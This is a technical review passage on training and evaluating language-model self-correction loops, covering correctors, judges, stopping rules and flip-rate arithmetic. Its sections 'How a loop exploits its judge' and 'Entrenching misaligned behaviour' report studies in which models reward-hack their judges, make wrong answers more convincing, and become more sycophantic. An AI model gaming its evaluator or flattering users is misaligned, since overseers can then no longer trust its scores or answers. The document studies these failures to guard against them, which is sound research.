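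For now, the choice between a shared model and a separate corrector is mostly practical. A shared model takes fewer resources to store and run, its training drafts stay up to date, and learning to correct can improve its first answers. A separate corrector is the only option when the developer can't train the generator. It can also be smaller and have different knowledge, and the developer can update it without affecting first answers. For a developer who can train both roles, two adapters on one frozen model are a reasonable compromise, since they keep the roles separate without storing a second full model.

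## Correcting answers that have no answer key

Most of the training described so far needs an answer key. But no program can reliably measure how helpful a reply is or how much harm it could do, or check whether every step of a written proof follows. For these tasks, a developer can collect good corrections for the corrector to imitate, or replace the answer key with a judge. The judge may be a reward model, which has learned to predict people's preferences, or a language model that scores answers overall or against a checklist. Training then works as before, with the judge's score as the reward. If the judge favours long answers, the corrector can raise its reward by writing longer ones.

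### Aligner

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small correctors to make other models' answers more helpful and less harmful. The training is entirely supervised, without reinforcement learning. The corrector learns to write a corrected answer y′ from a question x and an original answer y₀. Open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families wrote the original answers to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised these answers according to written principles, and left an answer unchanged if it already met them.

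In a warm-up stage, the corrector learns to copy the original answer before it trains on real corrections. Copying is a sensible place to start because most of a harmful or unhelpful reply may be worth keeping, although SCoRe is designed to prevent this habit. The warm-up improved the final results, but Ji and colleagues found it hard to say how many copying examples to use.

They justify the method by noting that the probability of a good final answer, summed over all possible drafts, is at least as large as the contribution from the one stored draft:

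p(y′ | x) ≥ p₀(y₀ | x) · pθ(y′ | x, y₀)

Raising the last factor therefore raises a lower bound on the whole system's performance. The bound is very loose because the chance that a generator writes one particular long answer is tiny. It is even looser for a generator that did not write the stored drafts, so only experiments can show whether Aligner transfers to such a generator.

Ji and colleagues used the same correctors, without retraining, on answers from 11 generators. The table shows how much the 7-billion-parameter corrector reportedly improved on the generators' own answers to two sets of safety questions.

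| Generator | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 26.4% |

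The averages are 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, but that figure matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and on reasoning about dialogues. Correction made the answers of Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, much less harmful. But a corrector that learns by imitation can do little to improve answers that are already better than its training examples. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were safer on average than the corrections in the training data, and correction hardly changed how harmful they were.

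The corrector's size made little difference on these questions. Average helpfulness gains were 18%, 22% and 20% for correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and harmlessness gains rose only from 22% to 26%.

### Correcting sentences and single harms

Aligner has to write the whole corrected answer, so the result depends heavily on its ability. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces this dependence by correcting one sentence at a time. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text, so an early fix can prevent errors later in the answer. Like Aligner, Stream Aligner is trained with supervised learning.

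According to the abstract, a 2-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama2-70B-chat by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, but the results section gives 76.1% for helpfulness. GPT-4 judged these answers and had also helped to write the training corrections, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. In maths, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%, and a 70-billion-parameter corrector did hardly any better.

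Harmlessness kept rising with more corrected sentences, but helpfulness started to fall after a certain number because the answers became too wordy. A developer who tracked only harmlessness would therefore correct too many sentences.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single corrector with six, each for one type of harm, such as social bias, profanity or violence. Each corrector is a small adapter on the generator. Another adapter, the router, reads the answer and either lets it through or chooses a corrector. The adapters take effect only after a trigger phrase, so they can reuse the generator's stored computation on the earlier text. As a result, the wait for the first corrected token does not increase as the conversation gets longer.

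The router worked well, with an F1 score above 80% on three safety datasets, but the trained correctors were less impressive. When two judge models compared the corrected answers with the originals, untrained Granite models did about as well as the adapters trained on them.

The training data may be partly responsible. Campbell and colleagues paired each harmful draft with a safe answer to the same prompt, but the safe answer need not share anything with the draft. In one example, the draft offers advice on manipulating someone, while the "correction" only asks what the user wants to know. A model trained on such pairs learns to replace the draft rather than remove the harm and keep the rest.

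Campbell and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, and no published study seems to have used it to train a separate corrector for helpfulness or harmlessness. The closest method is RCO, which trains a critic using a judge's comparisons of revisions.

GRPO can amplify noise in the judge's scores. If four corrections score 7.0 and four score 7.1, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 2 and 9. A group of equally good corrections would then produce a full-sized update from noise alone. Dr. GRPO keeps such updates small by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

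### Training on written proofs

Reinforcement learning has gone further with mathematical proofs. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, trained SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that writes, checks and repairs its own proofs. It first learned by imitating solutions, checks and repairs from a larger model, and was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers could be checked. In the last stage of training, another language model, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored each solution 1 if the whole argument was valid and complete, and 0 otherwise.

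Failed proofs from this stage become drafts:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the grader marks them.
2. If the average mark is below 0.5, the software turns the failed solutions into new prompts. Each contains the problem, the failed solution, and an instruction to find the errors, fill the gaps and write a complete proof.
3. These prompts make up about 20% of later training batches.
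4. If a repair fails too, the software does not turn it into another prompt.

The last rule keeps training from repeatedly returning to problems the model can't yet solve. If only one proof in a group succeeds, the software also saves it and adds it to a later group for the same problem, so the model has a successful example to learn from even if all its new attempts fail.

A language-model grader may react unpredictably to odd formatting, so the software first checks each response for leaked formatting markers, unmatched markers around the model's reasoning, and severe repetition. It replaces any response that has any of these faults with a standard fallback answer. This blocks tricks that rely on formatting, but a well-presented false argument can still persuade the grader.

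The table shows scores after each stage. AnswerBench marks only the final answer, while ProofBench marks the whole proof.

| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
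| With a correction loop at test time | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Training on proofs added 13 points on the advanced problems and almost nothing elsewhere. But this stage introduced the proof grader, the repair prompts and the saved proofs together, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the repair prompts.

In the test-time loop, the model writes a proof, revises it, then keeps listing the faults it finds and revising until the proof passes repeated checks or the budget runs out. This raised the overall ProofBench score from 57.6% to 70.2%, and the model's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from 21 to 35 points out of 42, the gold-medal line. The two Olympiad scores are not strictly comparable because an automatic grader gave the 21 and human experts gave the 35.

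The loop also uses a lot of computation. On problems from the 2026 US olympiad, the median draft took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 29,000. One revision and one check therefore roughly double the number of tokens used, and the loop may need several of each. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation alone.

### How a loop exploits its judge

A judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Errors that vary between answers do matter, because choosing high-scoring answers also selects for errors in their favour. Suppose that revisions are as likely to be worse than their drafts as better, that the judge's random errors vary as much as the true differences in quality, and that both follow bell curves. A revision that the judge rates two points above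 its draft is then only one point better on average. If the model also learns what the judge tends to overrate, the errors stop being random and the gap between the rated and true improvement can widen.

Reward hacking can happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit 23 college application essays for five rounds. A second copy of the model commented on each version and scored it from 1 to 10, and the editor used the comments and scores in the next round. Three human readers scored each version by the same written criteria, and no reader saw two versions from the same sequence of edits.

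When GPT-3.5 both revised the essays and judged them, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A third copy of the model, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones.

One published example shows that a small edit can raise a score. The judge's feedback on an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team recommended deeper reflection. The editor added two sentences at the end about how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership, and the judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9. The editor then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7.

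The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising by the end. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) likewise found that models overrate their own work more as rounds go on, but that larger models do so less. But a larger model may not prevent every kind of exploitation. In *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues studied harmful side effects, such as tweets that became more toxic as a model revised them to attract attention. They concluded that neither scale nor better prompting solved the problem.

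Training against a judge can produce a much larger gap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answers. The task was GSM8K, whose answer key gives an independent measure of accuracy. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Wrong answers became more convincing to the original judge, which accepted 65% of them before training and 89% afterwards. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%, so the lower initial acceptance rate gave no lasting protection.

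A judge can also be too unreliable to guide revision at all. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into web-page code and revised the code seven times in response to a judge. A fixed measure of similarity to the correct table, hidden from both the model and the judge, fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed, although 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

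The judge's comments did not cause the decline in this experiment. When Kim removed them and told the model only to improve its output, quality fell by the same amount on the 99 tables available for comparison. The model tended to rewrite correct tables in its usual style, such as by turning a section label in the first column into a full-width heading.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to give the editor and the judge different histories. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each could see. When GPT-3.5 saw the same number of rounds in both roles, the judge's scores clearly diverged from human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays, this does not show that the gap disappeared.

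A judge that sees each essay alone also looks promising for monitoring a loop, since its scores stayed close to the human ones. However, that judge never gave feedback, so the editor had no chance to learn what earned high scores. The judge might become less accurate if the loop optimised for its scores.

Another common safeguard is to keep a revision only if the judge prefers it. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), revision without this check made answers longer but not consistently better. With the check, the fourth revision beat the original answer in every comparison. The evaluation again relied on preferences between pairs of answers, so a shared bias could explain some of the improvement.

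Kim tested the same idea against the hidden measure of quality and got much worse results. On the financial tables, the version with the highest judge score was worse on average than the first draft. Using other judges did not help, and choosing between pairs was no better than choosing at random. Kim also tried accepting a revision only if it beat the current version's score by a set margin. On the financial tables, every margin either lowered average quality or rejected every revision. On the other set, the best margin captured 44.5% of the possible improvement, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

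It worked better to tell the model to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly required a change. Without the judge's comments in the prompt, the share of financial tables that suffered a severe loss fell from 3.6% to 0.8%. On the other set it fell from 2.2% to 0.7%, but this involved too few tables to be statistically significant. The instruction did not improve average quality, and it did not reliably reduce severe losses when the prompt also included the judge's comments.

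Better feedback helps too, but it usually requires the answer key that these tasks lack. In *Pride and Prejudice*, comments from a model that could read a reference text greatly reduced bias. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, rewarding exact matches with the reference answer raised accuracy by three points without inflating the judge's scores. *COBALT* (2026) trained a code-writing model on deliberately faulty test feedback to teach it not to follow every test result. This removed some of the exploitation but left a considerable amount.

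Many answers without a key still have parts that a program can check, such as length, format, or whether a revision has dropped a required item. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) recommends letting such checks overrule the judge. The evidence comes from systems that revise prompts instead of answers, but the same failures could easily occur in a correction loop. In one case, a revision removed the judge's scoring instructions from the prompt, so the software could not read the judge's output and recorded a default score of 3. Those defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores were, so the system selected the broken prompt as an improvement.

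In another case, a prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for written explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi also recommends held-out test cases and planted cases that a system could pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score reveals the problem. These precautions are sensible, but the report draws on experience with working systems and does not test each precaution in a controlled experiment.

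Even with safeguards, the judge that guides the revisions should not also evaluate them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a judge for feedback but scores the results with a program, on tasks that a program can score. If the same judge did both, or if a second judge made similar mistakes, changes that the first judge wrongly favored would be counted as improvements. For helpfulness or harmlessness, people can rate a sample of the answers instead.

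### Entrenching misaligned behaviour

Training a model on its own revisions can also reinforce its bad habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, using its own outputs instead of an answer key. In one of them, self-refinement, the model revises its drafts and is then fine-tuned to give answers like the revised ones directly.

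The researchers first made 108 deliberately flawed models by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some exploited loopholes in tasks (reward hacking), and others gave harmful answers on many subjects after learning from a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment). A third group confirmed users' wrong answers to maths problems (sycophancy). A fourth relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and the methods that generate training answers did not consistently strengthen or weaken this behaviour.

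The table shows the change in each behaviour's rate, in percentage points. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned a subset of the models on their own unrefined first answers.

| Behaviour | After self-refinement | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −10 to −12 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| Sycophancy | +7.8 | −0.7 |

Most of the fall in reward hacking also occurred in the control, so it probably came from training on the model's own text. The rise in sycophancy did not occur in the control. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. If a draft agrees with the user, a review may only improve how the agreement is worded.

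The evidence against self-refinement in particular is weaker than it appears in the table. Africa and Mani report that sycophancy differed significantly from the control only with another method, which keeps answers that agree across different formats. They also induced the flaws artificially and relied on language-model judges for many of the measurements. Their models learned to imitate refined answers, so the result may not apply to a corrector whose rewards come from an answer key.

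The risk also depends on when training happens. Across the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. A developer who trains on refined answers should therefore deal with sycophancy first.

The developer should also test for behaviours other than the one they hope to reduce. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Using an outside reward model to choose the training answers also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so a developer who uses one still needs to test the model again after training.

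## How many rounds to run and when to stop

A correction loop can run for any number of rounds, but every round costs computation and may spoil answers that were already right. Let a be the current accuracy, c the wrong-to-right rate and d the right-to-wrong rate. A round keeps a share 1 − d of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones, so the next accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

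The change is (1 − a)c − ad, the repairs minus the spoiled answers. The two balance when accuracy reaches

L = c / (c + d)

A round raises accuracy only while a is below this limit. If the rates stay the same, accuracy after t rounds is

a(t) = L − (1 − c − d)^t · (L − a(0))

so each round closes the same share, c + d, of the remaining gap.

Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are right and the corrector repairs 20% of the wrong ones, which adds 8 right answers. If it spoils 5% of the right ones, 57 stay right and accuracy rises to 65%. If it spoils 15%, 51 stay right and accuracy falls to 59%.

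| Right-to-wrong rate | Drafts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| 15% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

A more accurate generator needs a more cautious corrector. A round leaves accuracy unchanged when d = c(1 − a)/a, where a is the share of drafts that are right, c is the share of wrong drafts the corrector fixes, and d is the share of right drafts it spoils. If c is 20%, the corrector can spoil up to 13% of right drafts without lowering accuracy when a is 60%, but only 2.2% when a is 90%. In practice, the limit for a strong generator is probably even lower, because its errors tend to be hard to fix.

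The limit is also convenient for comparing correctors. The transitions Kumar and colleagues reported for SCoRe on MATH imply a limit of 24% before training and 86% after. Using the answer key to decide when to stop would make d zero and the limit 100%, but a deployed system has no answer key.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and tested it with eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close, and for Llama3-8B the two rates stayed nearly constant. When they replaced this model's first answers to set its starting accuracy at different levels from 0% to 100%, accuracy converged to the same value each time.

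That last experiment placed wrong answers on questions regardless of difficulty, whereas a real generator makes most of its mistakes on questions it finds hard. Draft quality may therefore still matter in a long loop, even though the result seems to imply that it doesn't.

### Why real loops level off sooner

A constant wrong-to-right rate means that the errors left after several rounds are as easy to repair as the first ones. Usually the corrector fixes the easy errors first and the harder ones remain. In the 5% example, suppose the corrector has a 40% chance of repairing each of 20 wrong drafts and can never repair the other 20. The average repair rate is still 20%, so accuracy after the first round is still 65%. But accuracy after five rounds is 70.6% instead of 75.3%, and its limit is 71% instead of 80%. In the fifth round, the corrector repairs only 13% of the remaining wrong answers.

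*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit this pattern. In the first round of an ordinary loop on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B repaired 42.3% of wrong drafts and made 2.0% of right ones wrong. At those rates, accuracy would level off at 95%. Starting from 74.0%, the formula predicts 94% accuracy after five rounds, but the actual figure was 87.5%.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall, which constant rates like those in the examples can't explain. Wu and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case. They cut the first answers short, and from the third round they altered numbers or conditions in the corrector's copy of the question. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds, then fell to 12% by the sixth.

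*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes over time without such interference. It tested six models for five rounds on questions about whom a pronoun refers to and questions that invite common misconceptions. The models either wrote an answer or chose one from a list, and could see their earlier answers. The table shows the models' average accuracy with the simplest prompt.

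| Questions | Format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Written | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns | Multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 37.5% | 38.2% |
| Misconceptions | Written | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions | Multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

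Rahmani and colleagues also counted how often answers changed between right and wrong. Written answers changed often, and many early changes corrected wrong answers, but later rounds turned more and more right answers wrong. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed in either direction, so most wrong first choices remained.

They conclude that written answers improve quickly and then drift. The averages support this only weakly, since scores rose and then fell on just one of the two written tasks, and by about two points. Some individual models changed a lot. On the misconception questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B's written answers fell from 81% to 72% in the first round. With 95 questions, this means at least 9 of its 77 right answers (12%) became wrong.

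The formula explains how accuracy can stay flat while many answers change. At the 80% limit in the first example, each round corrects four of every hundred answers and spoils four others. The formula does not explain why written answers went wrong more often in later rounds, because it assumes this rate is constant.

### Correcting only when a gate predicts an error

A gate predicts whether a draft is wrong and sends only suspect drafts to the corrector. If it flags a share h of the wrong drafts and a share f of the right ones, the repair rate becomes hc and the spoiling rate becomes fd. With a gate that flags 80% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones, the corrector that spoils 15% of right drafts would repair 16% of wrong drafts and spoil 3% of right ones. The first round would then raise accuracy from 60% to 64.6% instead of lowering it to 59%. Later rounds will help less than the formula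 predicts if the gate keeps failing to flag the same wrong answers.

An early study, *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), treated when to correct, where the error is and how to fix it as separate problems. It trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to correct answers to school maths problems. One kind of correction used only the whole draft, and the other also used a marker at the first suspected error. Correcting every GSM8K draft without the marker gained at most one point, and made the smaller model worse. Correcting only the drafts that the answer key marked wrong gained about ten points, so the models had learned how to fix errors but not how to tell which drafts needed correcting.

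Havrilla and colleagues used an outcome reward model, which predicts whether an answer is right, to decide when to refine an answer. On GSM8K, it correctly judged 85% of the larger model's final answers. It was less useful for locating errors because it tended to predict failure wherever the generator usually failed. If the generator was bad at division, the reward model could give a division problem a low score before the generator had made any mistake.

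They therefore trained a second reward model to judge steps. In its training data, they labeled a step as sound if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. This model judged 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for the outcome model, but it judged only 80% of final answers correctly, a lower share than the outcome model did.

The two kinds of correction each fixed about 28% of the larger model's wrong drafts, but often different ones, so at least one succeeded on 41%. Keeping the early steps works well when the mistake is in the last line, while a full rewrite can replace a bad approach. In the final system, the outcome model chose among the draft and both corrections, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 65%. Choosing among three fresh answers scored about 8 points lower than this system.

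### Accepting only corrections that score higher

Choosing between a draft and its correction protects correct drafts, even after the corrector has changed them, as long as the scores are reliable. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this over several rounds. Its system cuts off a suspect answer at a chosen point, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and has the same model continue.

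Reinforcement learning trains only a small network that chooses the cut. For each failed answer, it tries eight cuts, and the model writes eight continuations from each. The reward for a cut is the share of its continuations that end in the right answer. The gate is a second small network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

Across four models and six maths benchmarks, one round of correction averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for fresh answers. Much of this gain came from answers finishing within the 8,192-token limit. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, fresh answers matched or slightly beat the corrected ones for two of the three models tested.

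The gate made little difference to accuracy. Replacing it with the answer key raised the average only to 55.9%, which Jeon and colleagues take as evidence that the gate is nearly ideal. But correcting every answer gave 55.2%, so even a perfect gate would gain less than a point over correcting everything. The gate mainly helped by avoiding about a fifth of the corrections.

One experiment compared two rules over up to three rounds of correction with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The selective rule accepted a correction only if the gate's score rose, and stopped when the answer repeated. The other rule always replaced the old answer. Under both rules, most of the gain came in the first round. The selective rule gave better results after one round, but further rounds didn't improve them and sometimes made them slightly worse. With constant replacement, Qwen3-4B kept improving through the third round,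 while Qwen3-8B peaked in the second and then declined slightly.

Under the selective rule, a wrong answer with too high a score may have blocked later correct ones. Stopping at the first repeated answer could have had the same effect, and the experiment did not test the two separately.

Wu and colleagues compared acceptance with a rule based on the limit L. A critic votes eight times on whether an answer is right, and the software turns the votes into a probability b that it is. If a correction fixes a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d, the expected gain from correcting is (1 − b)c − bd, so the system corrects the answer only while b is below c/(c + d). An alternative rule keeps a new answer only if it gets at least five more votes than the best one so far. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K. In the last two columns, the corrector read an altered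 question.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary loop | Qwen2.5-3B, altered question | Llama-3-8B, altered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.0% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Always correct, five rounds | 87.5% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Correct while b is below L | 84.5% | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| Require five more votes | 81.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

Always correcting worked best in the ordinary loop, where the corrector rarely made a right answer wrong. The losses with altered questions are far larger than expected in normal use, but they show how the rules behave when a corrector goes badly wrong. The probability rule failed with Llama because its critic accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes barely distinguished between them. Requiring five more votes avoided that failure but lost about half the possible gain in the ordinary loop.

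A developer should test the critic on labelled answers before relying on its probabilities. A margin is not a guarantee either, as Kim found with financial tables.

### Stopping when the answer repeats

A system can also stop when the answer no longer changes, which requires no critic. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) replaces a fixed number of rounds with a rule that ends the loop once successive answers have stayed close in meaning for several rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that the changes to a text shrink roughly exponentially over repeated revisions, to a small remainder, and suggests stopping once they stay below a threshold.

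However, a repeated answer can still be wrong. If a corrector copies a draft that ends in 33 + 20 = 53, the loop stops whether or not 53 is the right answer. Models that have learned to copy will trigger this rule almost every time, as will multiple-choice answers like those in Rahmani and colleagues' experiments.

*TASR* (2026) studies a system that answers questions as new documents arrive. The system stops when an answer repeats and its estimated chance of being right exceeds 25%. With repetition as the only test, about 3% of runs stopped on a wrong answer before the crucial passage arrived. Adding the confidence check turned roughly half of these into right answers. The check may help less in a correction loop, where another round often brings no new information.

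### Weighing a round against its cost

A round that improves the answer may still cost more than the improvement is worth. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat this as a stopping problem in which the system continues only while

value of a point × expected gain in points > cost of a round

In one experiment, three models revised programs over ten rounds to use less time and memory, and the best program so far was kept. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily by a quarter of a cent to one cent per round.

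The best policy in the model is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. This result depends on two conditions. The score must never fall, which holds because the system keeps the best program, and the expected gain from another round must shrink as the score rises. Once that gain drops below the cost of a round, it stays below. On 50 new problems, this rule gave a better balance of quality and cost than running any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

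The scores came from running the programs against tests, and any program that failed them scored zero. A deployed system would need its own tests to use the same rule, because repeated correction can raise a language-model judge's score without improving the program.

When answers are either right or wrong, a developer can compare each round's average gain with the compute it uses. In the example with a limit of 80%, the first four rounds gain 5.0, 3.8, 2.8 and 2.1 points. If half of the original errors are impossible to repair, the first three gain 5.0, 2.8 and 1.5. A developer who requires at least 2.5 points from each round would run three rounds in the first case and two in the second. The first round gains the same in both cases, so the developer also has to measure later rounds on questions with known answers. Loops that combine several answers in each round, such as ParaGator, need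 their own measurements because the formula assumes a single draft.

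## Testing whether correction helps

If accuracy rises after correction, the extra computation may deserve the credit instead of the corrector, or the gain may depend on an answer key that no deployed system has. A test that separates these possibilities has five steps:

1. Measure accuracy on the same questions before correction and after each round.
2. Count the wrong drafts that became right and the right drafts that became wrong, and report both rates.
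3. Spend the same computation on fresh answers from the generator, take a majority vote, and compare.
4. Repeat the measurements on drafts from generators that played no part in training.
5. Score the system as it would run in use. The answer key may mark the final answers, but it may not choose the drafts, pick the best round or end the loop.

Comparing first answers with corrected ones can mislead if the generator gets worse instructions than the corrector. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this problem in a test of Self-Refine. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear. Correction raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first answers covered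 81.8%, and correction lowered this to 75.1%. Drafts and corrections should also have the same length limit, since a corrector can otherwise gain just by finishing answers that were cut off.

### Two correctors with the same gain

Suppose two correctors each receive 1,000 drafts, 600 of them right. Both raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, but in very different ways. The last two rows show the results for a weaker and a stronger generator if the flip rates stayed the same.

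| | Corrector A | Corrector B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts repaired | 60 of 400 (15%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Right drafts spoiled | 10 of 600 (1.7%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Accuracy after correction | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy if 30% of drafts were right | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy if 90% of drafts were right | 90.0% | 72.5% |

B is much better for the weak generator but would make the strong generator's responses much worse. B would also gain more from a gate that detects correct drafts, because it fixes more wrong drafts and spoils more correct ones.

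The gain is also less certain for B. The standard error of the net gain is about √(R + S)/N, where R is the number of repaired answers, S the number of spoiled answers and N the number of questions. This is 0.8 points for A and 1.9 for B. A's true gain therefore probably lies between 3 and 7 points, and B's between 1 and 9.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for 29 open models with no special training in correction. The table shows four results on GSM8K and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

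| Model and task | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of wrong drafts. The smaller one made nearly a fifth of its right drafts wrong but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its drafts were right to begin with. The larger one made right drafts wrong far less often but lost accuracy, because 89% of its drafts were already right.

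The 17% is suspicious, however, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 84% on GSM8K with a single answer in Motwani and colleagues' experiments. The prompt, a length limit or the way the software read the answers probably lowered the score of the first answers in Zhang's test, and the second pass may have recovered accuracy that a better first prompt would have achieved.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same either because revision never changes whether an answer is correct or because its repairs and new errors nearly cancel out. OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K questions right both before and after revision because its checking step never changed whether an answer was correct. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also ended almost where it started, but it repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31.

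A correction loop can look efficient because it never runs. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a method that tries again only if the model labels its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled its answer right on all 300 questions, so Reflexion scored well for the compute it used because it generated only one answer per question. A report on any loop with its own stopping rule should therefore include how often the loop ran.

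### What the same computation could buy

Comparing a loop of one draft and three corrections with a majority vote over four fresh answers is not quite fair, because the loop processes more tokens. Both methods write four answers, but each correction also has to read the previous answer. If the question is 200 tokens long, the instruction to correct is 100, and every answer is 1,000, each correction reads 1,300 tokens, while a fresh answer requires reading only the 200-token question.

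| System | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | Fresh answers at the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fresh answers and a vote | 800 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 4 |
| One draft and three corrections | 4,100 | 4,000 | 8,100 | 6.75 |
| The same, with all earlier answers kept in the prompt | 7,100 | 4,000 | 11,100 | 9.25 |
| One draft and three corrections, with a 300-token critique before each | 8,900 | 4,900 | 13,800 | 11.5 |

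A comparison at equal total tokens should set the simple loop against a vote over six or seven fresh answers, and the loop with critiques against a vote over eleven or twelve.

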